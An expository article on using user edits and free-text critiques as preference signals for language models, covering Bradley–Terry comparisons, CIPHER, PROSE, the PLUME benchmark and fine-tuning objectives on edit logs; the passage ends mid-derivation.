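# Natural-language critiques and user edits as preference signals for language models

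## What do edits and critiques tell a model that a choice between two answers does not?

Preference learning adjusts a language model's outputs to what people want, based on how they react to those outputs. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants, first learns to continue text, and its developers then train it further on human feedback. Much of that feedback comes from people picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. People who use a model for their own work also react by rewriting its output or saying what is wrong with it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that developers have to recruit annotators to rank outputs, which is expensive, whereas a user who fixes a draft before sending it does so for her own reasons.

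Take an example adapted from the conference slides of Gao and colleagues. A user asks an assistant to summarise an article on the origins of farming and gets back long paragraphs. She wanted something for her notes. Suppose one of three things happens next:

- she sees a second summary, shorter and in bullet points, and prefers it;
- she rewrites the draft herself as three bullet points;
- she types "too long for my notes" and leaves the draft alone.

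A user's latent preference is what she wants but has not told the model. Gao and colleagues conjecture that a short text, which they call a preference description, can capture it. For a simulated user (a language model playing the part of a person) who takes notes from Wikipedia pages, they used "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Users may leave such preferences out of their requests because most are not prompt engineers, as Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) remark in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, and they may not even be aware of all their preferences.

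### Preferring the other summary

Her choice of the second summary is a pairwise comparison, a judgement that one output is better than another with no reason given. A dataset of such judgements is a long list of triplets: the prompt $x$, the preferred output $y'$ and the rejected output $y$. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability of each choice:

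$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two summaries have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one summary's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%.

A reward model learns such scores from data and then stands in for human judgement. Developers typically fit it to comparisons and then train the LLM to produce outputs that score well. Annotators don't have to say how good a summary is in absolute terms, according to the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026); the reward model only has to rank the two summaries in each pair correctly. The drawback is that the scores have no fixed zero, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction.

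The Bradley–Terry formula can also fail to describe the data. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then gives the closest choice probabilities that have the Bradley–Terry form, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the dataset.

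A worse problem, even where the formula holds, is that the two summaries differ in many ways at once and the choice does not show which difference mattered. Suppose the second summary is one unit ahead on each of three features: it is shorter, it has bullets, and its wording is plainer. Let the reward be a weighted sum of these features. A user who puts a weight of 2 on brevity and nothing on the rest picks the second summary 88% of the time. So does a user who puts the 2 on bullets, or one who puts two-thirds on each feature. Nobody can tell these users apart from this pair alone, although they would want quite different things from the next draft. A fit with the usual penalty on large weights gives the three features equal credit, but the choice provides no evidence for that split over the others.

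Real systems face this problem with far more than three features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use a text encoder that turns each option into 4,096 numbers. They argue that the standard model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice. People find some causes more plausible than others. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we suppose that she liked the small classes and the liberal arts focus, not that she likes universities that come early in the alphabet.

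More comparisons help if they separate the features, for instance by setting a short paragraph against a long one. In ordinary data, the features tend to occur together. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and the same increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more. But raters also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so the ratings don't show whether they liked the length itself or the facts they thought longer answers contained. A reward model that pooled all these ratings would probably learn to favour long answers, against our note-taker's preference.

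A reward model can make the right choice for a reason its human raters would not have given. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. In one example, two answers explained the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rated both as factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Across the models tested, about 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, and the figure for one smaller model was 44%. Another LLM judged critiques as flawed when they did not match the human critique, so some may have given sound reasons that the annotator happened not to mention. Still, a training signal that checks only the final choice rewards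 a correct choice equally whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features and noisy judgements make a learned reward more likely to give credit to the wrong features. A system that then optimises this reward drifts away from the cases in the training data, towards behaviour whose predicted reward is high but whose true reward is low.

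A second gap between choices and preferences remains however many comparisons are collected. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes any task whose goal concerns a mental state that behavioural data do not measure, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour. In its fictional example, a smart pantry restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to keep it in check by buying small bags, but the pantry orders large ones because they get eaten. It predicts eating very well, and more data of the same kind would improve its predictions without making the owner happier. It lacks an account of how wants lead to actions. The paper compares this to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return is useless without the physics of sound in water.

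Edits and critiques are behaviour as well, so they do not escape the inversion problem. They do leave much more to work back from.

### Rewriting it as three bullet points

An edit is a user's revision of a model's draft, recorded as a pair of the draft and the revised text. In Gao and colleagues' slides, the user turns the farming summary into three bullets, changes "It began" to "Originated", and shortens full sentences to phrases. The revision keeps nearly all the facts, including the mention of the Fertile Crescent.

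The user made every difference between the original summary and her edited version, whereas the differences between the two summaries she chose from came from whatever produced them, and most may have meant nothing to her. Her edit shows where she intervened and what she put there instead. It also gives weak evidence about what she left in, such as the mention of the Fertile Crescent, which she could have cut.

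An edit also gives a rough measure of the user's effort. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or fragments of words) that turns the draft into the revision. Gao and colleagues use it to measure how much effort the draft required of the user. It is a crude measure of what she cared about. Deleting "likely" from "likely in the Fertile Crescent" takes almost no editing and turns a guess into an assertion, while putting the whole text in bullets takes many edits and changes no facts. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) make a similar criticism of methods that compare two versions by matching strings in *Making Revisions Understandable*, a survey of research on text revision. These methods often lump together different kinds of changes, and they miss paraphrase and moved text.

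An edit doesn't include the writer's reason for making it. The survey separates what changed from why, and lists purposes that researchers commonly distinguish, including correcting grammar, formatting, adding information, checking facts and simplifying. One revision can serve several of these purposes. Our user may have cut the summary to three bullets because she likes bullet points, because she likes brevity and bullets were the quickest way to get it, or because she had only three lines left on a notebook page. Any of these reasons would explain her edit to the summary, but each implies something different about how she would want an email written.

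People stop editing when a draft is good enough to use, so the edited text is not necessarily the response they would most like to have. Misra and colleagues observe that users may improve a response only partly, leaving it far from the best one.

### Writing "too long for my notes"

A critique is a person's free-text remark on what is good or bad in an output. In five words, our user named the feature that bothered her and the purpose that made it a fault, which neither her choice nor her edit had done. This rules out the other summary's plainer wording as an explanation, or at least makes it much less likely.

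Her remark leaves out nearly everything a writer would need to fix the draft. She doesn't say how short it should be or which facts to cut, and she doesn't mention bullet points. She also doesn't state the scope of her remark, meaning the situations in which she intends it to apply. "My notes" might cover this article or every article she summarises, and the phrase doesn't indicate how long her emails should be.

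Some evidence from real people suggests that such remarks track how they judge answers. PRISM participants could comment freely on each conversation, and Chen and colleagues picked out the comments that asked for shorter or longer responses. Their rules found at least one request for brevity from 7% of participants and at least one request for more length or detail from 24%. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The estimated difference between someone who never made such a request and someone who made one every time was 6.16 points, about enough to cancel the average preference for length, though few people are at that extreme. The link also held when the analysis used only earlier conversations. In a survey beforehand, the same people had rated broad attributes such as factuality or creativity, but those ratings did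 not predict how much weight they gave length.

This evidence has two limitations. Requests made after a conversation had no detectable link to how the person weighed length in that same conversation, so they seem to be better evidence of a person's general preferences than of the reason for a particular rating. The analysis was also exploratory, and its rules caught perhaps a fifth of the requests a human coder would have found.

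A stated reason can also be mistaken. Chen and colleagues note that psychologists have long known that people explaining their judgements often give a plausible theory of what should have influenced them rather than what did. Our user may say a text is "too long" when the real problem was that she could not find anything in it.

### From feedback to training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce target texts. When the target is the edit, SFT treats the three bullets as the right answer to that prompt and raises the probability of exactly those words.

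Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a preferred text and a rejected one. It raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. If a user edited paragraphs into bullets, the bullets would be the preferred text and the original paragraphs the rejected one.

A third way to learn from the same edit is to train a reward model using the edit distance as a penalty on the draft. Misra and colleagues build on the fact that one edit supplies all three signals. A choice between two answers supplies a pair, which suits DPO or a reward model. A critique has to be converted before any of these methods can use it, because it contains no target text, second output or number. Critiques are also scarce. Wang and colleagues note that human critiques are expensive to collect and that most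 existing datasets contain only the verdicts.

### Taking her at her word, or asking why she said it

All of these methods depend on an interpretation of the feedback. A literal interpretation treats the three bullets as the ideal summary and takes "too long for my notes" to mean only that the summary is too long. An assistant that interpreted the critique this way would cut the paragraphs by half but keep them as paragraphs.

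Under the pragmatic reading, the assistant infers the preference that best explains why the user gave this feedback rather than some other, given her situation and the effort it took. If length had been her only complaint, she could have deleted two sentences. She retyped the whole thing as bullets, so the layout probably mattered to her. In the remark, she mentioned her notes when "too long" would have been enough. Notes are usually terse and often in bullets, so the assistant might try bullets although she never asked for them. It would not read much into a clumsy phrase she left in place, because fixing it may not have been worth the effort.

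This is how people ordinarily understand one another, and it provides the account that Kleinberg and colleagues ask for of how what people want leads to what they do. But the assistant's inference depends on that account being correct. If her notebook really had three lines left, the pragmatic assistant has wrongly inferred that she likes bullets and will keep using them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a related case, in which a robot learns its objective from a person who may or may not be choosing her actions to teach it. They proved that interpreting her actions literally is more robust than interpreting them as teaching when the robot may be wrong about which kind of person it faces.

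An evaluation of any method that learns from edits or critiques should measure how much of the user's latent preference the method recovers, and whether it recovers more when it models why the user gave the feedback. It should also identify the cases where the method's interpretation of the feedback, whether literal or pragmatic, teaches the model something the user never wanted.

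## How can a program infer a stated preference from a user's edits?

A program can show a language model the draft and the user's revision, ask it what the user seems to prefer, and put its answer in the prompt for the next draft. Gao and colleagues built a framework around this idea, PRELUDE (PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits), and an algorithm within it, CIPHER. Several later methods reuse their tasks or start from their algorithm.

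Gao and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed. Fine-tuning a separate copy for every user would be expensive, and the results of developers' pre-release safety tests may no longer apply to a retrained model. A written description of the user's preferences takes up almost no space, and the user can read and correct it.

### The protocol

In PRELUDE, a user and an assistant work through $T$ rounds. Each round $t$ goes as follows:

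1. The user supplies a context $x_t$, such as an article she wants summarised.
2. The assistant infers a preference description $f_t$ from the earlier rounds and writes a draft $y_t$ that follows it.
3. The user revises the draft into $y'_t$, guided by her latent preference $f^*_t$. If she changes nothing, $y'_t = y_t$.
4. The assistant incurs a cost equal to the edit distance between the two texts.

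The assistant's goal is to keep the total cost low:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

There is no separate training phase, so the bad drafts at the start count as much as the later ones.

PRELUDE makes the strong assumption that a single latent preference drives all the edits a user makes in a given context, and that an assistant that knew this preference would leave her as little to edit as possible. If our note-taker turns the farming summary into bullets and also corrects a wrong date, only the bullets express a preference, but PRELUDE attributes both changes to the same preference.

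Gao and colleagues concede that users may make edits that don't fit their preference, and that a model may follow a correct description badly. They therefore compare every method with an oracle, which is the same model with the true preference in its prompt. Even a perfect description of the preference would not remove the editing that the oracle's output still needs.

A user's preference can also change with the context. Someone may want an informal tone in an email to her family and a formal one in an email to a colleague. The assistant then has to infer both what her preferences are and when each one applies.

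### How CIPHER works

CIPHER keeps a history of past contexts, each with a description. When a new context arrives, it takes these steps:

1. A text encoder turns the context into a vector, and CIPHER retrieves the $k$ past contexts whose vectors point in the most similar direction.
2. If $k$ is greater than 1, the language model merges their descriptions into one, $f_t$. If $k$ is 1, CIPHER uses the retrieved description as it stands.
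3. The model writes a draft from the context and $f_t$.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER computes the edit distance.
5. If the distance is above a threshold $\delta$, the model has to explain the edit in a short phrase, and CIPHER stores this phrase as the description for the round. If the distance is at or below $\delta$, CIPHER stores $f_t$ again.

When our note-taker asks for her first summary, the history is empty, so she gets the default paragraphs. She rewrites them as bullets, and from this edit the model might infer the preference "concise, bullet points". When she next asks for a summary, of an article on irrigation, CIPHER retrieves that phrase and the model writes bullets. If she doesn't edit this draft, CIPHER stores "concise, bullet points" again, this time linked to the irrigation article.

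CIPHER treats an edit below the threshold as confirmation of the current description. Gao and colleagues chose this because a model prompted to explain an edit nobody made will wrongly output that the user has no preference. But CIPHER adds a draft the user was too busy to fix to the history in the same way as one she liked, and later rounds can retrieve it. If she accepts the first draft, CIPHER stores an empty description as her preference.

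The prompt for step 5 asks for the user's "generic preference" and for only those preferences "that are widely used". The prompt for step 2 asks for the "most represented" preferences among the retrieved ones. Both instructions reduce the risk of reading too much into one odd edit, but they also make a user's unusual preferences harder to infer.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, for 200 rounds each. GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user's preference depended on the document's source. In the summary task, the preferred style was a retelling for young children for news articles, brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages, a tweet with emojis for research abstracts, questions and answers for film reviews, and a short second-person narrative for Reddit posts.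 The email task had four sources, with preferences such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The assistant was not told which source a document came from.

Gao and colleagues first asked the simulated user whether a draft suited the user's style, and had it edit the draft only if the answer was no. They added this first step because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit directly, even in drafts that already met the preference.

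They compared CIPHER with methods that used edits in other ways. One inferred a single description after the first five rounds and kept it to the end. Another inferred a new description each round from all past edits. A third wrote no description and put the five most relevant past edits into the prompt as examples, a technique called in-context learning. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are the two text encoders they tried for retrieval.

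| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five past edits in the prompt (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, $k=5$, MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, $k=5$, BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 1,851 |

With the better encoder for each task, CIPHER reduced the edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Since users still had to edit the oracle's output, a fairer measure is how much of the gap between no learning and the oracle CIPHER closed. This works out to $(48{,}269 - 32{,}974)/(48{,}269 - 6{,}573)$, or about 37%, for summaries and about 78% for emails. For each summary, the user's edits fell from about 241 tokens without learning to 165 with CIPHER, compared with 33 with the oracle.

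Most of this improvement came from smaller edits. The share of drafts the user accepted untouched rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. On summaries, CIPHER used about 300,000 tokens per run, compared with 800,000 for the method that put past edits in the prompt and 150,000 for no learning.

Gao and colleagues also measured whether the descriptions were right. They counted a description as correct if its BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, was higher with the true preference for that document's source than with the preference for any other source. The versions of CIPHER scored between 48% and 57% on summaries, where guessing would give 20%, and between 36% and 49% on emails, where guessing would give 25%. The test is lenient, because a description can miss most of a preference and still be closer to it than to the others. It also ranks the methods differently from edit distance,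 since the version of CIPHER with the lowest edit distance on emails had the least accurate descriptions of the four.

### One description for every document

Both methods that kept a single description did worse on summaries than not learning at all. Gao and colleagues suggest that a description pushes the model further towards one style than it would go by default, so the user has more to edit when the style is wrong. For example, if the user wants questions and answers about a film, a fairy tale full of playful language probably needs more editing than a plain paragraph.

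The results fit this explanation. The single descriptions had close to chance accuracy on both tasks, as expected for a description that stays the same whatever the source. The method that stopped learning after five rounds also gave results that varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17,466 on summaries. It used the same description for the remaining 195 rounds, so its results depended a good deal on which documents came first.

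On emails, a single description did help, reducing the total from 31,103 to 24,562 when the assistant learned it from the first five rounds. The email preferences conflict less with one another than the preferences for a children's story and for bullet points do. A context-free description is therefore reasonable when a user's preferences are much the same everywhere but harmful when they vary, and an assistant does not know in advance which kind of user it has.

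CIPHER avoids the problem only if it retrieves the right past contexts. On summaries, 76% of the contexts that the best version retrieved came from the same source as the new document. On emails, only about 26% did, no better than picking at random from four sources. This seems inconsistent with the accuracy of the email descriptions, since descriptions taken from random sources should match the right one only about a quarter of the time. Unless the retrieval errors happened to follow a helpful pattern, one of the two measurements is wrong. Either way, the large gain on emails is poor evidence that CIPHER matched preferences to contexts.

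### What the descriptions missed

By round 19, CIPHER's description of what the user wanted for Wikipedia pages included concise, bulleted summaries, but also a question-and-answer style apparently left over from the film reviews. By round 124, the description had become "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting", which still omitted the parallel structure that the user wanted.

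Gao and colleagues manually reviewed the failures on summaries and found that most arose when the model tried to explain an edit. It often missed that the user wanted short sentences or had switched the text to the second person, even when the edit clearly showed it. It rarely inferred subtler preferences, such as inviting personal reflection. More detail was lost when the model merged retrieved descriptions. If some contained "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the merged version often dropped the second person.

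Gao and colleagues also asked seven people they knew to judge 15 pairs of summaries in each comparison, with the majority vote deciding each pair. CIPHER's summary beat the one written from past edits in 11 of 15 pairs (73.3%). They report that CIPHER had a win rate of 23.7% against the oracle, which is impossible with 15 pairs, because three wins would give 20% and four would give 26.7%. The safest conclusion is that CIPHER lost clearly to the oracle.

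In a second test, three people edited a mixture of 20 summaries from CIPHER and the oracle without knowing which was which. Their total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for the oracle's, and they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries and 76.7% of the oracle's unchanged. The researchers had told them which preference to edit for, so the test shows how well CIPHER's summaries met an assigned preference, but not whether CIPHER could learn a preference that someone actually had.

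### Testing a description by writing from it

CIPHER generates one explanation for each edit and never checks whether it is right. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) added a check in which the assistant writes a new text from the inferred description of the user's preference. If that text still differs from what the user wrote, the description must be missing something.

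The first test of PREDICT used a small grid world, where preferences are simple enough to score exactly. Each simulated user liked one shape and one colour, disliked one of each, and walked around collecting objects based on these preferences. PREDICT had to infer the likes and dislikes from a written account of the objects collected. The overlap between the inferred and the true preferences (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a version that made a single guess. PREDICT therefore got a good deal wrong even with four preferences in a fixed format. This was partly because users also picked up objects they had no feelings about when these lay on their route, and the written account didn't show the route well enough to identify those objects.

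PREDICT led to PROSE, which Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, applied to writing alone. PROSE learns from texts that users wrote themselves, without a draft in front of them. It first retrieves up to three relevant earlier samples and merges the descriptions it inferred from them. Then it does the following:

1. The assistant writes its own version of the user's text, following the current description.
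2. A language model compares the two versions and makes the fewest changes to the description that would bring the assistant's version closer to the user's.
3. The assistant writes again from the new description. This repeats until the texts match, the description stops changing, or five rounds have passed.
4. The model splits all the descriptions from these rounds into components, such as "use emojis", and rates how well the user's relevant earlier texts support each one, from −2 (strongly contradict) to +2 (strongly confirm). PROSE drops components whose average falls below a threshold.

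In one example, the user's true preferences included rhetorical questions, words in capitals and the style of a tweet. The first description included the questions and the capitals. Later ones added hashtags, then limited them to one or two, and went back and forth on emojis. None of the five descriptions stated that the user wanted a tweet. The final step removed components that described one article rather than the user, such as "include personal details about characters". In another example, it also removed a nearly correct component, "Use rhetorical questions sparingly", because the user asked them more often than that.

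### A different benchmark

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues thought PRELUDE was a poor test of such methods, partly because edit distance measures the wrong thing. They gave a model the same instruction twice, asking for a haiku about hot dogs, and once asked it for a single short sentence. The two haikus were 17 token edits apart, but one of them was 16 edits from the sentence.

They also objected to the yes-or-no stage, since a draft that meets most of the preference can go unedited, just like one that meets all of it. Many of PRELUDE's preferences overlap, and four of the five summary sets include "short", "brief" or "concise". Other preferences, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. The last objection was that a draft influences the person who edits it, and Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, later found such an effect in real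 people.

Their own benchmark, PLUME, keeps PRELUDE's document sources but has GPT-4o, as the simulated user, write each text from scratch. Its preferences are deliberately strange. For example, the user who wanted brief bullet points from Wikipedia now wants a rhyming screenplay with modern slang and semicolons. No model writes that way by default, so it is easy to see whether a method has learned anything. However, PLUME therefore tests whether a method can recover conspicuous preferences, while much of what a real user wants may be close to the default and harder to detect.

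PLUME has two main measures, both scored by GPT-4o. Preference similarity rates from 0 to 4 how similar the inferred description is to the true one. Preference compliance rates from −2 to +2 how clearly the assistant's text shows each true preference. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave assistants different parts of the true preference, the two measures correlated at 0.73. In PRELUDE, the correlation between description accuracy and edit distance was −0.43, where −1 would mean that better descriptions always went with less editing.

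### Where PROSE's improvement comes from

The table gives average results on PLUME across both tasks and four language models. The last column rescales the compliance scores so that an assistant without any description is at 0% and the oracle is at 100%.

| Method | Similarity | Compliance | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, $k=1$ | 1.44 | 0.14 | 40% |
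| Single guess with PROSE's prompts | 1.34 | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 | 73% |
| User's texts in the prompt | none | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE plus user's texts | 1.37 | 1.49 | 88% |
| Oracle | 3.87 | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE beats CIPHER by 33 percentage points, but it beats the method in the third row, which works like CIPHER and uses PROSE's prompts, by only 12. The other 21 points come from better prompts. That's not surprising, because CIPHER's prompt asks only for widely used preferences, and the benchmark's users have unusual ones, such as wanting screenplays that rhyme. With GPT-4o, CIPHER's descriptions were also about 60 characters long, half the length of the true ones, while PROSE's were several hundred. The earlier results for PREDICT are similar. It beat CIPHER by 41 points, but beat a single guess made with its own prompts by only 9.

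Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed each step in turn to measure its contribution. Comparing the user's text with the assistant's draft, rather than reading the user's text alone, added 3.8 points. Allowing several rounds of refinement added 7.8 points, and writing a new draft after each round added another 3.2. The final consistency check added only 1.7 points because most of the components it removed had little effect on the assistant's writing. With all these steps, PROSE used about six times as many tokens as the single guess.

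PROSE's descriptions scored only 1.49 out of 4 on similarity, barely above CIPHER's 1.44, although the texts written from them complied much better. Part of the reason may be that "use hashtags" and "include emojis" together produce something like a tweet, but the wording doesn't closely resemble "write in the style of a tweet". A list of such features is enough if the only goal is a good next draft, but it is less useful to a person who wants to check what the assistant has inferred about her. PROSE did pull ahead of CIPHER on similarity with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, so better models may produce better descriptions as well as better drafts.

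Putting the user's earlier texts in the prompt beat PROSE on average, though the two were about level with GPT-4o, at 1.32 for the texts and 1.35 for PROSE. The texts worked better for structure, such as the layout of a screenplay, and PROSE worked better for tone, such as sharp criticism. Combining them gave the best results. A description takes only about a tenth of the prompt tokens, and a user can read a few hundred characters more easily than her old emails.

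Sixteen people also compared outputs, preferring those from the combined method to those from the user's texts alone in 69.4% of cases and to CIPHER's in 91.8%. Since every comparison included the combined method, these figures do not measure how well PROSE's descriptions work without the examples.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran PROSE on PRELUDE, this time telling every method which source each document came from. On summaries, the average edit distance was 108 with no description, 34 with CIPHER at $k=5$, 9 with PROSE and 1 with the oracle. CIPHER closed about 69% of the gap between no description and the oracle, compared with 37% in the original test. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but this suggests that much of CIPHER's trouble with summaries came from having to work out which preference applied. On emails, PROSE did slightly worse than CIPHER by edit distance and about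 the same by compliance. The accuracy measure failed on emails, giving an empty description 25% and PROSE 1%.

### Later changes to the approach

PROSE loses some of the advantages of learning from edits. If a user has to write her own summary before the assistant can learn from it, she has already done the work she wanted to delegate, though the assistant could use emails she wrote earlier. Edits also show what she left unchanged, and a more recent method in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses this information. After each revision of a summary, a language model lists the preferences it infers from what the user changed and what she left alone, and the next prompt includes the list. This method needs no retrieval, but it applies the same list to every article, so a user whose preferences vary by source could run into the same problem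 as before.

Other systems try to separate edits that express a preference from edits that don't. *DoubleAgents* (2025), which helps people plan and send emails to coordinate with others, has a model describe each change and the situation in which the user made it. For example, the model might write that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first writing to a colleague about dates. If an email edit changes only content, such as a date, the model must report that there is nothing to learn, whereas PRELUDE's assumption would count the corrected date as a preference.

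The method in *Actionable Feedback* (2026) records the intent behind each edit a doctor makes to an AI-written summary of a hospital stay. It labels the edit as global if most clinicians would have made it, or personal if it reflects one clinician's style or view of what to include. For example, other clinicians would probably also want to replace a vague admission diagnosis with the one that the hospital later established. CIPHER could record this correction only as the individual doctor's preference, perhaps for precise terms.

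*Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a tool for making video clips with AI that tries to avoid mistaking a single choice for a habit. The tool stores preferences with their context, for instance that a user who wants to convey loneliness favours empty space over a centred figure. It waits for consistent evidence before treating a preference as stable, and asks the user to confirm it before applying it to a new task.

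Applying a preference to a new situation remains difficult even when the program has plenty of history. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tested a system that infers preferences from a user's past requests and uses them to fill in details when it calls other software. When the right choice had never appeared in the history, the system scored 77.9 out of 100 on details the user had stated and 30.4 on details it had to infer from the user's preferences. The second score was still higher than those of the alternatives tested.

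Two other studies compare descriptions with different ways of representing a user. *PersonalBench* (2026) compares a style profile, which a model extracts from up to ten of an author's posts, with five of the posts themselves. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes PLUME's preferences as given and tries to make the model follow them by adjusting its internal activations, so it does not address how a program would find out what the user prefers.

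Misra and colleagues, who use edits to train the model's weights, relaxed PRELUDE's assumption that an edit reflects the whole preference. They simulated a strong user, who edits for every part of her preference, and a weak user, who might fix only a draft's length and narrative voice in one round and ignore everything else. A program can't infer the weak user's full preference from a single edit, so it has to combine evidence from many rounds. CIPHER's merging step is badly suited to this because it keeps the preferences that come up most often and may drop one that she acted on only once.

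## What does a model learn when it is trained on edits?

A model can also be fine-tuned on many partial edits, without anyone putting the user's preference into words. Gao and colleagues avoided fine-tuning partly because it can make a model worse at other tasks. Misra and colleagues studied what fine-tuning can achieve with edits from one user or from many.

Training starts from a log of $n$ records, each with a context $x$, the model's draft $y$ and the user's revision $y'$. After training, the model answers new requests, and its score is again the amount of editing its drafts need.

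### One edit, three training objectives

$p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes $y$ given $x$, and $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the model that wrote the logged drafts. Training starts from $p_0$.

**Imitation.** SFT maximises the average log-probability of the revisions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y'_i\mid x_i)$$

The draft does not appear in this formula. SFT assumes that the user stopped editing because the text was now what she wanted.

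**Comparison.** DPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{p(y'_i\mid x_i)}{p_0(y'_i\mid x_i)}-b\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where the developer chooses $b$. The expression in brackets grows when training raises the probability of the revision relative to that of the draft. DPO assumes only that the revision is better than the draft, and both may be far from ideal.

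**Cost.** Let $c(x,y)$ be the average edit distance between a draft $y$ and whatever the user turns it into. The developer fits a function $f(x,y)$ to the distances in the log, and then uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, to minimise the average of

$$f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

over the texts that the model writes. The second term penalises the model for moving away from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This objective uses the revision only to measure how far it is from the draft. It assumes that users edit worse drafts more.

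### A user who fixes two faults out of five

Suppose our note-taker wants five changes to every summary: bullets, fewer words, plainer language, no introduction and dates in bold. She is busy, so she makes two of the changes, picked at random, and uses the result. Every revision in her log is therefore still missing three of the changes she wants.

If an editor fixes two of the five faults in each summary, a model that imitates her perfectly will write summaries with the other three faults remaining. More edits of the same kind will not help, because each fault is corrected in only 40% of the texts the model learns to reproduce.

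Comparing each revision with its draft gives better evidence. In 40% of the pairs, the revision has bullets and the draft does not. In the other 60%, neither text has them, so those pairs give no evidence about bullets. No pair has bullets only in the draft. The same is true of the other four changes. If training rewards each change separately, a summary with all five will score highest, even though she has never written one.

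Training on comparisons teaches a model which direction to change its output, but not where to stop. This does no harm with bullets, which are either present or absent, but it can with length. If a user cuts a response from 300 words to 240 when she would prefer 150, DPO teaches the model that 240 is better than 300, but the pair contains no evidence that 60 would be too short.

Edit distance is the least informative of the three here. If all five changes take the same effort, she edits a draft with five faults as much as a draft with two. A model that predicts her editing effort could identify a nearly perfect draft, but it could not distinguish a poor one from a mediocre one.

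### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues judge all three methods against the same ideal, which is the best solution of the cost objective when $f$ equals the true cost $c$:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model has the original model's probabilities, shifted towards texts that the user edits little.

They then need an assumption about how the user edits. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that she turns $y$ into $y'$. They assume that for any two texts

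$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{p^*(y'\mid x)}{p^*(y\mid x)}$$

The paper calls this the balance equation. For example, if the ideal model is four times as likely to write the bullets as the paragraphs, the user turns those paragraphs into those bullets four times as often as she would do the reverse.

The balance equation connects edits to the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparisons. Take two texts $y$ and $y'$, and leave out $x$ to keep the formulas short. The pair can enter the log in two ways. Either the model writes $y$ and the user turns it into $y'$, which has probability $p_0(y)\,q(y'\mid y)$, or the model writes $y'$ and she turns it into $y$, which has probability $p_0(y')\,q(y\mid y')$. Only the former counts as a preference for $y'$, so the odds in favour of $y'$ are

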